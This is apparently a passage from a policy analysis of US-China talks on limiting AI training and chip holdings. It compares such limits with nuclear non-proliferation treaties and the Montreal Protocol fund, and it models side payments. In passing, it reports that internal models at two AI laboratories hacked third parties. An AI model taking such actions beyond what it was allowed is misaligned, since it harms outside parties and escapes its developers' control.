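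An equal right to develop AI could mean that every state follows the same rule, which an equal ceiling on training runs would satisfy. It could also mean that every state has comparable resources. A freeze on compute holdings would violate that, because it would hold China to about a ninth of the American stock.

The closest thing to a Chinese negotiating position on limits is a post that CCTV, the state broadcaster, published around the start of September. Observers widely read it as Beijing's conditions for the autumn talks. According to the Center for American Progress, the first condition was that the two sides distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The second was that the United States prove its rules work equally well against its own companies, and the post singled out Anthropic.

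The first condition is close to a test for lock-in. A cap on training runs that might produce a dangerous model could meet it, but a freeze on every accelerator in the country, including those used to recommend videos, would look much more like competition.

The American think tank considers the second condition mostly met. Washington used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, but it did not restrict the Chinese models that anyone can download. Equal enforcement would still not protect China from being locked in, because a research budget proportional to compute holdings would preserve the American lead even if everyone complied.

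China's foreign ministry answered Amodei within two days. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development. In Xinhua's short report, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he neither accepts nor explicitly rejects a training limit. Omdia, an outside research group, believes that Beijing sees the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to secure an American advantage, according to BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development*, a summary of a Guardian article.

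Asia Times (2026) reported that in July Chinese state media and commentators were saying Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A Chinese official who believed this would treat an American request to slow down as a reason to wait.

In December several senior advisers rejected the calls more directly at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI simply because of one concern or another. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the South China Morning Post, reports that Gao wanted regulation to concentrate on making AI systems trustworthy. Gao is an adviser, so his remarks are weaker evidence of policy than a ministry statement. His objection also differs from the one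 about lock-in, because someone who thinks development comes first would reject an equal ceiling as readily as a freeze that favoured the United States.

These replies count against Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Beijing has a strong preference for arms control because it is behind. When the heads of leading American laboratories proposed slowing down, China's foreign ministry criticised them instead of encouraging them. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that China wants only rules that it can ignore while others obey. The proposal was also unattractive to China because it was linked to chip restrictions. Still, a government confident of gaining from a general slowdown would probably have received it more warmly.

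Chinese leaders express concern about losing control of AI. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi called for AI to be secure, controllable and always under human control. The Center for American Progress suspects that the Communist Party worries less about Chinese laboratories than about an American one rushing out a model that nobody can control. This fear is reasonable, since both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that internal models had hacked third parties.

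If the think tank is right about the party's view, the kind of limit matters a great deal to Beijing. A ceiling on training runs would restrain the American companies it worries about. If the limit only froze chip holdings, those companies could keep training with what they already have, and China would be accepting second place in chips for little gain in safety.

### The talks in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two sides described the discussion of AI differently. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposed that the countries coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The account records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it does not mention military AI, chips or training limits.

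Bessent gave a more specific version the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, reports that the leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. A third account, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a weak source for a diplomatic commitment, and "minimum guardrails" could easily be a loose description of what Bessent reported.

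If Bessent's version is accurate, it extends the understanding Presidents Biden and Xi reached in 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, that was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries in July 2026.

Both understandings concern how armed forces use AI, and neither changes how much compute a country may have. Bessent likewise said that the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that China was probably many years behind in chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips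 and export controls remained open after the meeting. So the two governments have come closest to agreement on terms that would not change their relative positions. This is to be expected if both care about relative gains, although two brief understandings are weak evidence for a general rule.

The record of these talks also gives China a reason to doubt any long agreement. The two governments opened an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. They agreed to start another in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A ten-year limit would have to last through at least two American presidential elections.

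### Countries with little compute

Other governments have mostly talked about access to AI. In 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a United Nations resolution, led by China, on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. India made "Democratizing AI Resources" a theme of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. These positions imply a demand for more chips, which a freeze agreed by Washington and Beijing would leave unmet for as long as it lasted.

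Richer countries make a similar complaint. McBride and Thierer note that the European Union stresses "digital sovereignty" and that President Macron of France has called for more AI development in Europe. They also cite Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Center on AI Governance and argues that AI will cause countries that lack the means to build it to fall further and further behind.

China has tried to turn these grievances into support. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, Asia Times reported. Those partnerships could make it harder for Beijing to sign a freeze, even on terms that suited China. It has campaigned against technological monopoly, and a freeze would mean accepting a division of the world's chips in which it came second and its partners had almost none.

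### What the statements leave out

These official statements all assume a continuing supply of chips. None of them addresses a halt in production, the date of a baseline or how long a limit should last once supply returned. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that Washington does not support the island's independence. The account treats Taiwan as a question of sovereignty and does not connect it to the accelerators produced there.

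Some of the reasons officials and commentators now give would hold up better than others if all chip production stopped. Bessent's would still apply, because China could keep training models on the chips it had. Gao's would be somewhat weaker, because China could build fewer large clusters even without a limit and so would give up less under one.

A complete halt in chip production would also weaken the claim that the United States can slow down only if something slows China too, because it would stop China's supply of new chips without further export controls. If only Taiwan stopped producing, the claim would become more persuasive in Washington, because Huawei would still be making chips while Nvidia mostly was not. American officials would then have their strongest reason to ask for a freeze on holdings. Beijing would also have its best grounds for calling the request technological competition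 under the CCTV post's first condition.

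## How close is the parallel with nuclear treaties?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanently divides its members into five states that may have nuclear weapons and the rest, which may not. India rejected it for reasons that a trailing state might give for rejecting a freeze on chips. But more than 180 other states without the bomb accepted it, which makes the treaty an awkward precedent for the objection that limits on AI training would lock in the leading state's advantage. The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty is a closer match because it would stop the production of material for nuclear weapons and leave existing stocks alone. After three decades, governments have still not agreed to negotiate it.

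### The terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Governments began signing the treaty in July 1968, eighteen months after the cutoff, so no state could qualify by rushing to test a bomb. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified.

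Under Article I, these five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire them. Article III requires the other members, but not the five, to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material.

States without nuclear weapons received two promises in return. Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but sets no deadline.

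The division is very hard to change. An amendment needs the votes of all five weapon states, so any of them can block a new date. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in May 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts which states may have nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cap how many the five permitted states may hold. The Soviet Union roughly quadrupled its arsenal between 1968 and the mid-1980s without violating the treaty. Under a freeze on chip holdings, by contrast, every state could keep some accelerators but none could add more.

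Negotiators could still borrow from nuclear treaties the idea of setting the baseline at a past date. If they announced a future baseline date while factories were still making chips, both sides would buy as many as they could before then. A complete halt in production would mostly remove this problem, although states could still compete for chips already in other countries.

### India's objection

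India wanted a treaty against nuclear proliferation but rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) gives the Indian version of events. Jaswant Singh was then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, and the essay appeared a few months after India tested five nuclear devices. Singh recalls that India called for an end to nuclear testing in 1954 and for a non-discriminatory treaty against proliferation in 1965. By then India had fought a border war with China, and China had tested a bomb. Two Indian prime ministers sought international guarantees of the country's security but did not get them. India decided not to sign the treaty in 1968 and carried out its first nuclear test in 1974.

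Singh's main argument is that the five nuclear powers should be consistent, either by disarming along with everyone else or by accepting that India has the same right to security. If nuclear deterrence protects Western countries, Singh asks, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" A Chinese official could make the same argument about compute by asking why the United States can safely hold nine million accelerators if it would be dangerous for China to hold two million.

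Singh also blames the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. He argues that India could have lived without openly building weapons as long as nobody had formally legitimised those of the five nuclear powers. The extension legitimised them permanently. This somewhat supports the earlier point that the lock-in objection depends heavily on how long a freeze lasts.

The essay defends tests that Singh's own government had just ordered, so its account of India's motives should be treated with some caution. Singh also complains at length about China's nuclear help to Pakistan, which would have worried India under any treaty, however fair. The treaty's inequality probably made it easier to reject, but China's bomb and the missing guarantees gave India a reason to want weapons in the first place.

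After the 1998 tests, India declared that it would stop testing and said it was ready to negotiate an end to producing material for bombs. Limits were easier for India to accept once it had a weapons capability that they would preserve.

### Why most states joined anyway

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had 57 members at the end of 1970 and now has 191, according to Knox and Squassoni (2021). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. This record is strong evidence that states without nuclear weapons don't generally refuse unequal terms.

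Early reactions were also a poor guide to who would join. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, four states opposed it and 21 abstained, according to the record published by the IAEA, the international nuclear inspection agency. All 25 except India eventually joined, while Pakistan and Israel voted in favour but never did. The hostile statements about AI limits in the previous section may be just as poor a guide to what governments would sign.

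*Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, a literature review, groups the explanations under national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits tied to the treaty, and domestic politics, and finds that researchers have not settled which matter most. Alliances, pressure from the superpowers and expectations about rivals are the most relevant here because they directly concern what a state could expect outside the treaty.

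Alliances gave some states another source of protection. In May 1968 Rostow, a senior American official, asked a graduating class of officers how long it would be before "Germany, Japan, Italy, India, and others" built the bomb, according to *The Nuclear Club*, a history of the treaty. West Germany, Japan and Italy, which the United States protected, all joined the treaty, while India, which had no such protection, did not. Four countries are too few to prove much, but Singh drew a similar distinction thirty years later, complaining that somebody's nuclear weapons protected most of the world but not southern Asia and Africa. African states joined anyway, probably because few of them had either a nuclear-armed enemy or the means to build a bomb.

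The superpowers also pressured reluctant states. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in the book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, attributes the treaty's success to decades of painstaking American effort. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2015 that neither coercion nor a fair bargain could have worked alone. In their account, the United States and the Soviet Union had to work together to coerce a few states, which was feasible only because most others complied willingly. They found support for this in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

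States were also more willing to give up the bomb if they expected their rivals to do the same. Knox and Squassoni cite a 1963 US Department of Defense study that listed the hope that nuclear weapons would not spread among the influences on a government's choice. Argentina and Brazil, which both abstained in 1968, set up mutual inspections in 1991 and later joined the treaty, but Pakistan had no such assurance about India.

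China could not count on any of this in a deal over compute. It would not rely on American AI for protection the way Japan relies on American nuclear weapons. China would also be harder to pressure. Under the nuclear treaties, both superpowers were allowed to keep nuclear weapons and could work together to press other states to comply. In an AI agreement, the trailing state would be one of the two powers needed to enforce it. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, argues that great-power rivalry is already eroding the cooperation that the nuclear regime depended on.

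Expectations about rivals are more promising, at least for a low ceiling on training runs, which would bind American companies as well.

France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, although it recognised both as weapon states and asked little of them. China's government had denounced it in the 1960s as a scheme to preserve a superpower monopoly. China joined as one of the five states that could keep their weapons. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of nuclear experts, counts 186 members without that right. Those members' willingness to join is weak evidence that China would accept a permanent second place in AI.

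States have rarely left the treaty, even though many are unhappy with how little the five have disarmed. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement after four weeks, as did those in 2015 and 2022, according to Dawn's *Nuclear non-proliferation, disarmament talks fail* (2026). Any member may withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but only North Korea has tried. An unequal agreement can therefore last a long time without satisfying its members, as long as they see no better option outside it.

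### The proposal to stop producing bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, usually plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty would ban producing either for weapons. In its narrow form, it would let each state keep what it had already made. A freeze on chip holdings would work in almost exactly the same way.

The UN General Assembly called for such a treaty in December 1993. The task of negotiating it went to the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that acts only by consensus. In 1994 the Conference asked the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find out what its members wanted the treaty to cover. According to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's research institute for disarmament, the main dispute in those discussions was how to treat existing stocks.

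Shannon's consultations did not settle whether a ban on producing fissile material should also cover existing stocks. *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) records that some delegations wanted to discuss only future production, others wanted to include past production, and a further group wanted to include matters such as the management of the material. The agreed mandate called for a ban on production and allowed any delegation to raise the other issues once talks began. States with opposite aims could all support this wording because it postponed the question of stocks.

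The delay did not make the question easier. Mian and Nayyar's *Playing the Nuclear Game* reports that in August 1998, three months after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan's ambassador said that Pakistan could not "agree to freeze inequality". The ambassador objected even to the word "cut-off", because it implied that the treaty would only stop future production.

A committee met late that year and achieved little. The conference then spent a decade arguing over its agenda, partly because the George W. Bush administration wanted a treaty without verification. In May 2009 the conference agreed, with Pakistan's consent, on a programme that included negotiations. Pakistan then disputed how to divide the time between working groups and how to choose their chairs. China, Egypt and Iran shared some of its concerns, and the year ended before talks began. By early 2010 Pakistan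 was openly refusing to let them start.

Pakistan's reasons have changed little since. According to IPFM's *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014), Ambassador Zamir Akram complained that year of unequal stocks and of the decision by the United States and other nuclear suppliers to exempt India, but not Pakistan, from long-standing trade restrictions. At the UN in 2025, Pakistan called a treaty limited to future production a "non-starter" and said the Shannon mandate had "outlived its utility". In another statement that year, it called such proposals "cost-free" for the states making them. Pakistan took over the rotating presidency of the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026 (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament*, 2026).

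Critics are right that a ban on producing fissile material for weapons would take little from the largest nuclear powers. Russia has about 88 tonnes of plutonium in weapons or available for them and the United States has 38.4 tonnes, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). The states that IPFM lists as still producing fissile material for military use include Pakistan, India and probably Israel, but not Russia or the United States.

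### Did refusal help Pakistan catch up?

The size of India's advantage over Pakistan depends on whether the plutonium from its power reactors is counted. Mian and Nayyar estimated that in 2009 Pakistan had enough uranium and plutonium for about 100 simple weapons, while India had enough weapon-grade plutonium for about 140. India had also separated almost seven tonnes of plutonium from power reactor fuel, enough for about 700 more weapons at ten kilograms each. India's lead was about 1.4 to one without this plutonium and more than eight to one with it.

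The disagreement over which accelerators count as Chinese resembles a dispute between India and Pakistan over plutonium. India says its reactor plutonium is fuel for a new type of power reactor, while Pakistan regards it as material for bombs. Both descriptions could be true, since the same stock could serve either purpose.

Newer estimates show how the stocks changed while the talks were blocked. In its *Countries* profile of India, IPFM estimates that the country has about 0.7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and 9.9 tonnes of reactor plutonium. Its profile of Pakistan estimates 0.58 tonnes of plutonium and 5.3 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2024. The table converts these stocks into simple weapons at the rates Mian and Nayyar used, which are 25 kilograms of uranium, five of weapon-grade plutonium or ten of reactor plutonium per weapon. It leaves out India's enriched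 uranium, which is mainly for submarines.

| Year | Pakistan | India, weapon-grade plutonium only | India, including reactor plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 100 | 140 | 840 |
| 2024 | 330 | 140 | 1,130 |

On the narrow count, Pakistan went from having fewer potential weapons than India to having more than twice as many. On the broad count, India's lead fell from more than eight to one to about 3.4 to one, but the 3.4 figure is uncertain because the estimate of India's reactor plutonium could be wrong by more than five tonnes either way. Each country has about 170 actual weapons.

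Pakistan was in much the same position as the trailing state would be in a shortage confined to Taiwan, and it used its chance to close the gap. Blocking the talks did not cause all of the increase, however, because negotiators might have taken many years to produce a treaty even with Pakistan's help.

Mian and Nayyar doubt that fear of inequality was Pakistan's only motive. In 1998 its foreign minister reported that nuclear scientists saw no harm in signing, because the country had enough enriched material. A decade later Pakistan was building new plutonium reactors that would be of little use under a ban, and the officials who ran them had an interest in continuing. The United States also did not press Pakistan very hard to sign, because it wanted the country's help in Afghanistan.

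Other governments may have found Pakistan's refusal convenient. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told President Clinton in 1999, "We will never sign the treaty." As long as Pakistan blocked talks, Israel did not have to repeat this in public. Beijing could likewise object to lock-in while having other reasons to refuse a limit on AI, such as a desire for secrecy or a belief that it will win, and better terms on chip holdings would not remove those reasons.

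China's conduct in these talks may be the best evidence in the nuclear record of how it would react to a freeze. China has about three tonnes of plutonium for weapons, roughly a thirteenth as much as the United States. According to the Pakistani think tank CISS (2026), the American representative complained at a recent session of the conference that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. The United States has also alleged that China could reach nuclear parity within four or five years. If that is even partly right, a freeze on production now would hold China back just as it was catching up.

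### Proposals that cover existing stocks

Pakistan suggested an alternative in 2006, when its ambassador, Masood Khan, called for states to transfer their stocks of fissile material to civilian use in stages, under inspection, starting with the states that had the most. The aim was for the remaining uninspected stocks to be equal and as small as possible. Some governments use the name "fissile material treaty", without "cut-off", for an agreement that would limit stocks as well as production.

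*Proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*, a guide from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a less demanding version. Under one draft, states would declare any material beyond their military needs, as well as material from weapons they later dismantled, and submit it to international monitoring. A state with large declared needs could keep a large stock, so this version might leave much of the inequality in place.

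Suppose negotiators applied Khan's rule to a leading state with 9 million H100-equivalents and a trailing state with 1 million. The leading state would put 8 million under inspection, for civilian use only, leaving each state with 1 million uninspected. The leading state could still earn money from the inspected chips, so it would lose much less than if it destroyed them. The trailing state would gain some protection against the use of those chips for military work or secret training, but it would still be far behind in civilian AI.

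It would also have to believe that the transfer would last. The record with plutonium is discouraging. The United States and Russia each promised in the 1990s to keep some of their military material out of weapons, and they eliminated part of it. Russia suspended its part of a later plutonium agreement in 2016 and formally left in October 2025. The United States ended its own programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered the material to industry instead. France has said it will use material from weapons dismantled in the 1990s to make new ones if necessary. Turning stored plutonium back into warheads takes specialised factories, whereas an owner could move accelerators from civilian to military work by loading different software.

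### The Baruch Plan

An earlier American proposal to control nuclear weapons failed when the trailing state was a great power. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all potentially dangerous nuclear activities, with penalties that no state could veto. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy existing bombs first. It refused to support Baruch's plan at the UN, and the plan was never carried out.

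Under the Baruch Plan, the two countries would have ended up with equal rights, but the order of the steps favoured the United States. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and admit inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. Even after the United States gave up its bombs, its scientists would have known how to build more. A training limit could create the same problem if China had to declare its chips and open its data centres before American companies stopped training.

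Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so fairer steps might not have been enough. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Nineteen years later, with a large arsenal, it helped to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had rejected nuclear controls as a trailing state and accepted them once it had caught up enough to be on the treaty's privileged side. China followed a similar path to the treaty. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they are more relevant to Beijing's likely choice than the decisions of a hundred smaller states.

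### Where chips differ from bombs and plutonium

Even a small nuclear arsenal can deter a state with a much larger one, and China has lived for decades with far fewer warheads than the United States. Compute has no obvious point at which a state has enough, because a state can keep finding uses for more. Limits that froze a state in second place could therefore be harder to live with for compute than for nuclear weapons.

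An equal limit is easier to design for AI training than for nuclear weapons, because a ceiling on training runs can give every state the same allowance and still let them all train useful models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could not have allowed every state a few nuclear weapons without defeating its purpose.

Accelerators also wear out, whereas plutonium lasts for thousands of years. At the 10% annual loss assumed earlier, a stock of chips shrinks to about a third of its original size in ten years. Once factories reopen, states that have agreed to cap the world's total compute have to decide who receives the replacements.

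Suppose the leading state has 9 million chips, the trailing state has 1 million, and an agreement allows 1 million new chips a year, just enough to replace losses and keep the total at 10 million. If each state replaces its own losses, the lead stays at nine to one. If they divide the new chips equally, the lead falls to 3.8 to one after three years and to 1.8 to one after ten, without the leading state handing over any working chips. No treaty on fissile material could reduce a gap this way, because the old stock would remain. The method would not work during a complete halt, because there would be no new chips to divide.

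Civilian use is another difference between AI and nuclear technology, although nuclear technology has plenty of it too. Of the world's 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, about 430 tonnes are not available for weapons. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes, more than the United States has available for weapons, and remains in good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors check how Japan uses the material, but the treaty doesn't limit how much it can own.

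A limit on training is closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every state has joined, while a freeze on chip holdings is closer to the proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which Pakistan has blocked. A training limit would leave a trailing state free to build data centres for hospitals, factories and online services, much as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects nuclear power. A freeze would restrict all of these to prevent one dangerous use. Since civilian services use a far larger share of the world's compute than of its fissile material, the economic loss would be much larger than from a freeze on fissile material.

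Finally, a few refusals can weaken a training limit more than a nuclear agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 95% of governments signed, still had value after India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. Even with that level of support, a training limit that the United States joined and China refused would lose most of its purpose, since one of the two leading developers would be free to continue.

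### Belfield's non-proliferation regime for chips

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes two arrangements borrowed directly from the nuclear system, along with a joint project among American allies. An International AI Agency would set safety and security rules for advanced AI and check that states complied. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop its members from exporting large numbers of advanced accelerators to any state that did not comply. Belfield models the agreement on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear exports to non-weapon states only under inspection.

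The agreement would develop in four steps. Chipmakers would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its transfers in a registry. Suppliers would then document every change of hands, with random audits. Next, chips would carry security features, such as a way to verify their location. Members would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the last step.

Belfield has a good argument that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each of the dual-use items that nuclear suppliers control has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement could begin with very few members. It would also leave most electronics unaffected, because only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip.

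The proposal has no equivalent of the nuclear treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967, the feature India most resented. Any state that met the rules could buy advanced chips, and one that failed could qualify later. Belfield nevertheless expects critics to call the proposal an unfair division between haves and have-nots, and thinks that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. A trailing state would also notice that the leader and its allies controlled the chip supply and, at least at first, the agency that decided who had complied.

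Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, given US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls and American fears of espionage. Belfield answers the objection that such an agreement would be antagonistic by arguing that existing controls already cut China off from advanced chips, while the agreement would offer a way to regain access. That is an advantage over export controls alone. But a regime without China would start as an agreement among the leading state and its allies, whereas both superpowers backed the nuclear treaty from the beginning.

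Two of Belfield's assumptions have also become less plausible since September 2024. Belfield treats smuggling as small and insignificant, but Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. Belfield also puts Chinese self-sufficiency years or decades away, but Huawei, though still far behind Nvidia, could be making 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Smuggling and domestic production both reduce what Beijing would lose by refusing an agreement.

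A more basic problem is that a shortage would weaken members' leverage over states outside the agreement. Belfield argues that states cannot easily stockpile advanced chips, because new generations soon make the old ones uncompetitive. An outside state would therefore fall behind even if it kept every chip it had. If chip production stopped completely, members would have no new generation to offer or withhold. They would lose their leverage just as the leading state's existing stock became most valuable.

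The members would have little more to offer if only Taiwan stopped producing. The threat would work best if the members could still produce chips and China could not. In the earlier example, China would then face a lead of twenty to one after three years, so the right to buy chips again would give it a strong reason to accept rules on training. But those rules would come from the states that had cut off its supply.

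## What could compensate a trailing state?

If a freeze on chips would leave a trailing state worse off, the leading state could offer a side payment, something of value in return for accepting the terms. AI chips, or time on them, would be the most direct compensation, but the leading state may refuse to provide either. It could instead offer money, trade, security promises or a share in decisions. Rich countries used a mixture of these to bring China and India into the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A comparable package for North Korea's nuclear programme lasted eight years before collapsing.

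### What the leading state could offer

Cash is the simplest compensation and probably the least attractive to Beijing. China isn't short of money, and money would buy few accelerators while production is halted. Washington would also worry that its payments would finance Chinese chip factories.

Trade concessions look more promising, because a shortage would make some goods much more valuable. China's cars, phones and machinery need ordinary chips, and factories in the United States, Europe and Japan make many of those. A guaranteed supply would help China where the shortage hurt most while adding almost nothing to its AI compute. Providing it would be expensive, since other buyers would want the same chips.

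China would more naturally offer minerals than receive them. It refines most of the world's rare earths, so it could offer a steady supply in exchange for a limit that constrained the United States more, such as an equal ceiling on training runs.

The leading state could also relax its export controls on goods such as aircraft parts, which would be a real concession. Relaxing controls on lithography machines or high-bandwidth memory would let China build more accelerators, which would amount to giving it compute after a delay.

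If a trailing state cares about relative gains because its rival might later use an advantage to coerce it, as Powell argued, then a believable security assurance against such coercion would make an unequal deal easier to accept. But such assurances are easy to give and hard to check. Beijing probably cares most about Taiwan, which Xi raised in Shenzhen, but if a war over Taiwan had caused the shortage, an assurance about the island would hardly be available.

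The leading state might get the best value from offering the trailing state a say in setting the limits. The two governments could jointly decide how to count chips, when to lower a ceiling and whether to continue a freeze. The most useful version would be a freeze that expired when chip production resumed unless both renewed it. The ratio between the two states' chip stocks would stay the same during the freeze, but the trailing state would know that it could start building again as soon as production resumed.

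### A payment in Gan's model

Gan's equations do not include payments between the two states. The figures here come from adding a payment to them, for the case in which the leader expects to get 60% of the control in a race.

Without a payment, the trailing state gains 1.38 from a joint pause and the leading state gains 1.62. Suppose the leading state pays 0.2, but only while both comply. The trailing state's gain rises to 1.58 and the leader's falls to 1.42. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2 to the trailing state and a race is still worth 0.76, so its temptation to cheat becomes:

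ξ = ln[(3.2 − 0.76) ÷ 1.58] ≈ 0.435

The leader now has the smaller gain, which caps what the two states will spend on monitoring, so the response window must be at least:

w ≥ 27 × 0.435 ÷ 1.42 ≈ 8.3 months

Without the payment, the figure is 11.15 months. Under Gan's catch-up times, the last date at which the agreement is supportable would move from month 2.9 to about month 13.

Larger payments help the trailing state further but create a problem at the other end:

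| Payment while both comply | Trailing state's gain | Leading state's gain | Window needed to deter the trailing state | Window needed to deter the leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 1.62 | 11.2 months | 3.7 months |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 1.42 | 8.3 months | 6.1 months |
| 0.4 | 1.78 | 1.22 | 7.0 months | 10.5 months |
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.12 | 6.3 months | 13.5 months |

Gan gives the trailing state 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader, which is no longer enough if the leader pays more than about 0.45. The leader would still prefer the agreement to a race, but the larger payment would make cheating more attractive and leave it less to spend on monitoring. This limits the payment to well below the 1.62 that the leader gains from cooperating.

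The timing of the payment matters almost as much as its size. If the leading state paid the whole 0.2 at the start and could not get it back, the window needed would fall only to 10.8 months. The trailing state would keep the money whether or not it cheated, so the payment would make joining more attractive but would not discourage cheating.

A payment can also make up for a freeze. In the earlier calculation for a halt, a payment of 0.2 would lower the share of control the trailing state needs under a freeze from about 36% to about 30%. In the Taiwan shortage, a freeze would reduce the trailing state's share of chips by nine points. Even if its share of control fell by the same amount, from 40% to 31%, the payment would keep the agreement acceptable. The leader could afford the payment because it gains whatever control the trailing state loses under a freeze.

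Payments also ease the problem of relative gains. Each unit paid narrows the gap between the two states' gains by two units, because it adds one to the trailing state's gain and takes one from the leading state's. In the earlier example, the leading state gained 6 and the trailing state gained 2, so the trailing state refused if it subtracted more than a third of its rival's gain from its own. If the leading state pays 1, the gains become 5 and 3, and the trailing state refuses only if it subtracts more than three fifths.

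All of this assumes that a government would trade control for money at a fixed rate, which is doubtful. The payments would also be large. Gan's units have no dollar value, but the payment of 0.2 is a quarter of each state's development cost in the model. If that cost were $650 billion, the amount four American companies planned to spend in 2026, the payment would be about $160 billion.

### The fund that brought China and India into the Montreal Protocol

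The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest precedent for buying the consent of states that arrived late. It required members to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, and gave developing countries ten extra years to do so. China and India refused to join. They wanted the countries that had caused the damage to pay for repairing it. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of the CFCs, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010).

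China and India had a strong bargaining position because China already had twelve CFC factories, India had four, and demand in both countries was growing fast. As long as they stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, that growth could have undone much of what its members achieved. A trailing state in AI would have the same kind of leverage over a training limit.

The members met in London in June 1990 and created a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs that developing countries would face in complying. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the UN environment agency's official record, India's representative told the meeting that the original text had discriminated against developing countries, that the new one met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's representative promised to recommend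 ratification. A year later China announced that it would join, according to a statement in Hansard (1991), the British parliamentary record. India joined in 1992.

Developing countries also held seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's first executive committee. Pfluger thinks this reassured governments that feared financial control by the donors.

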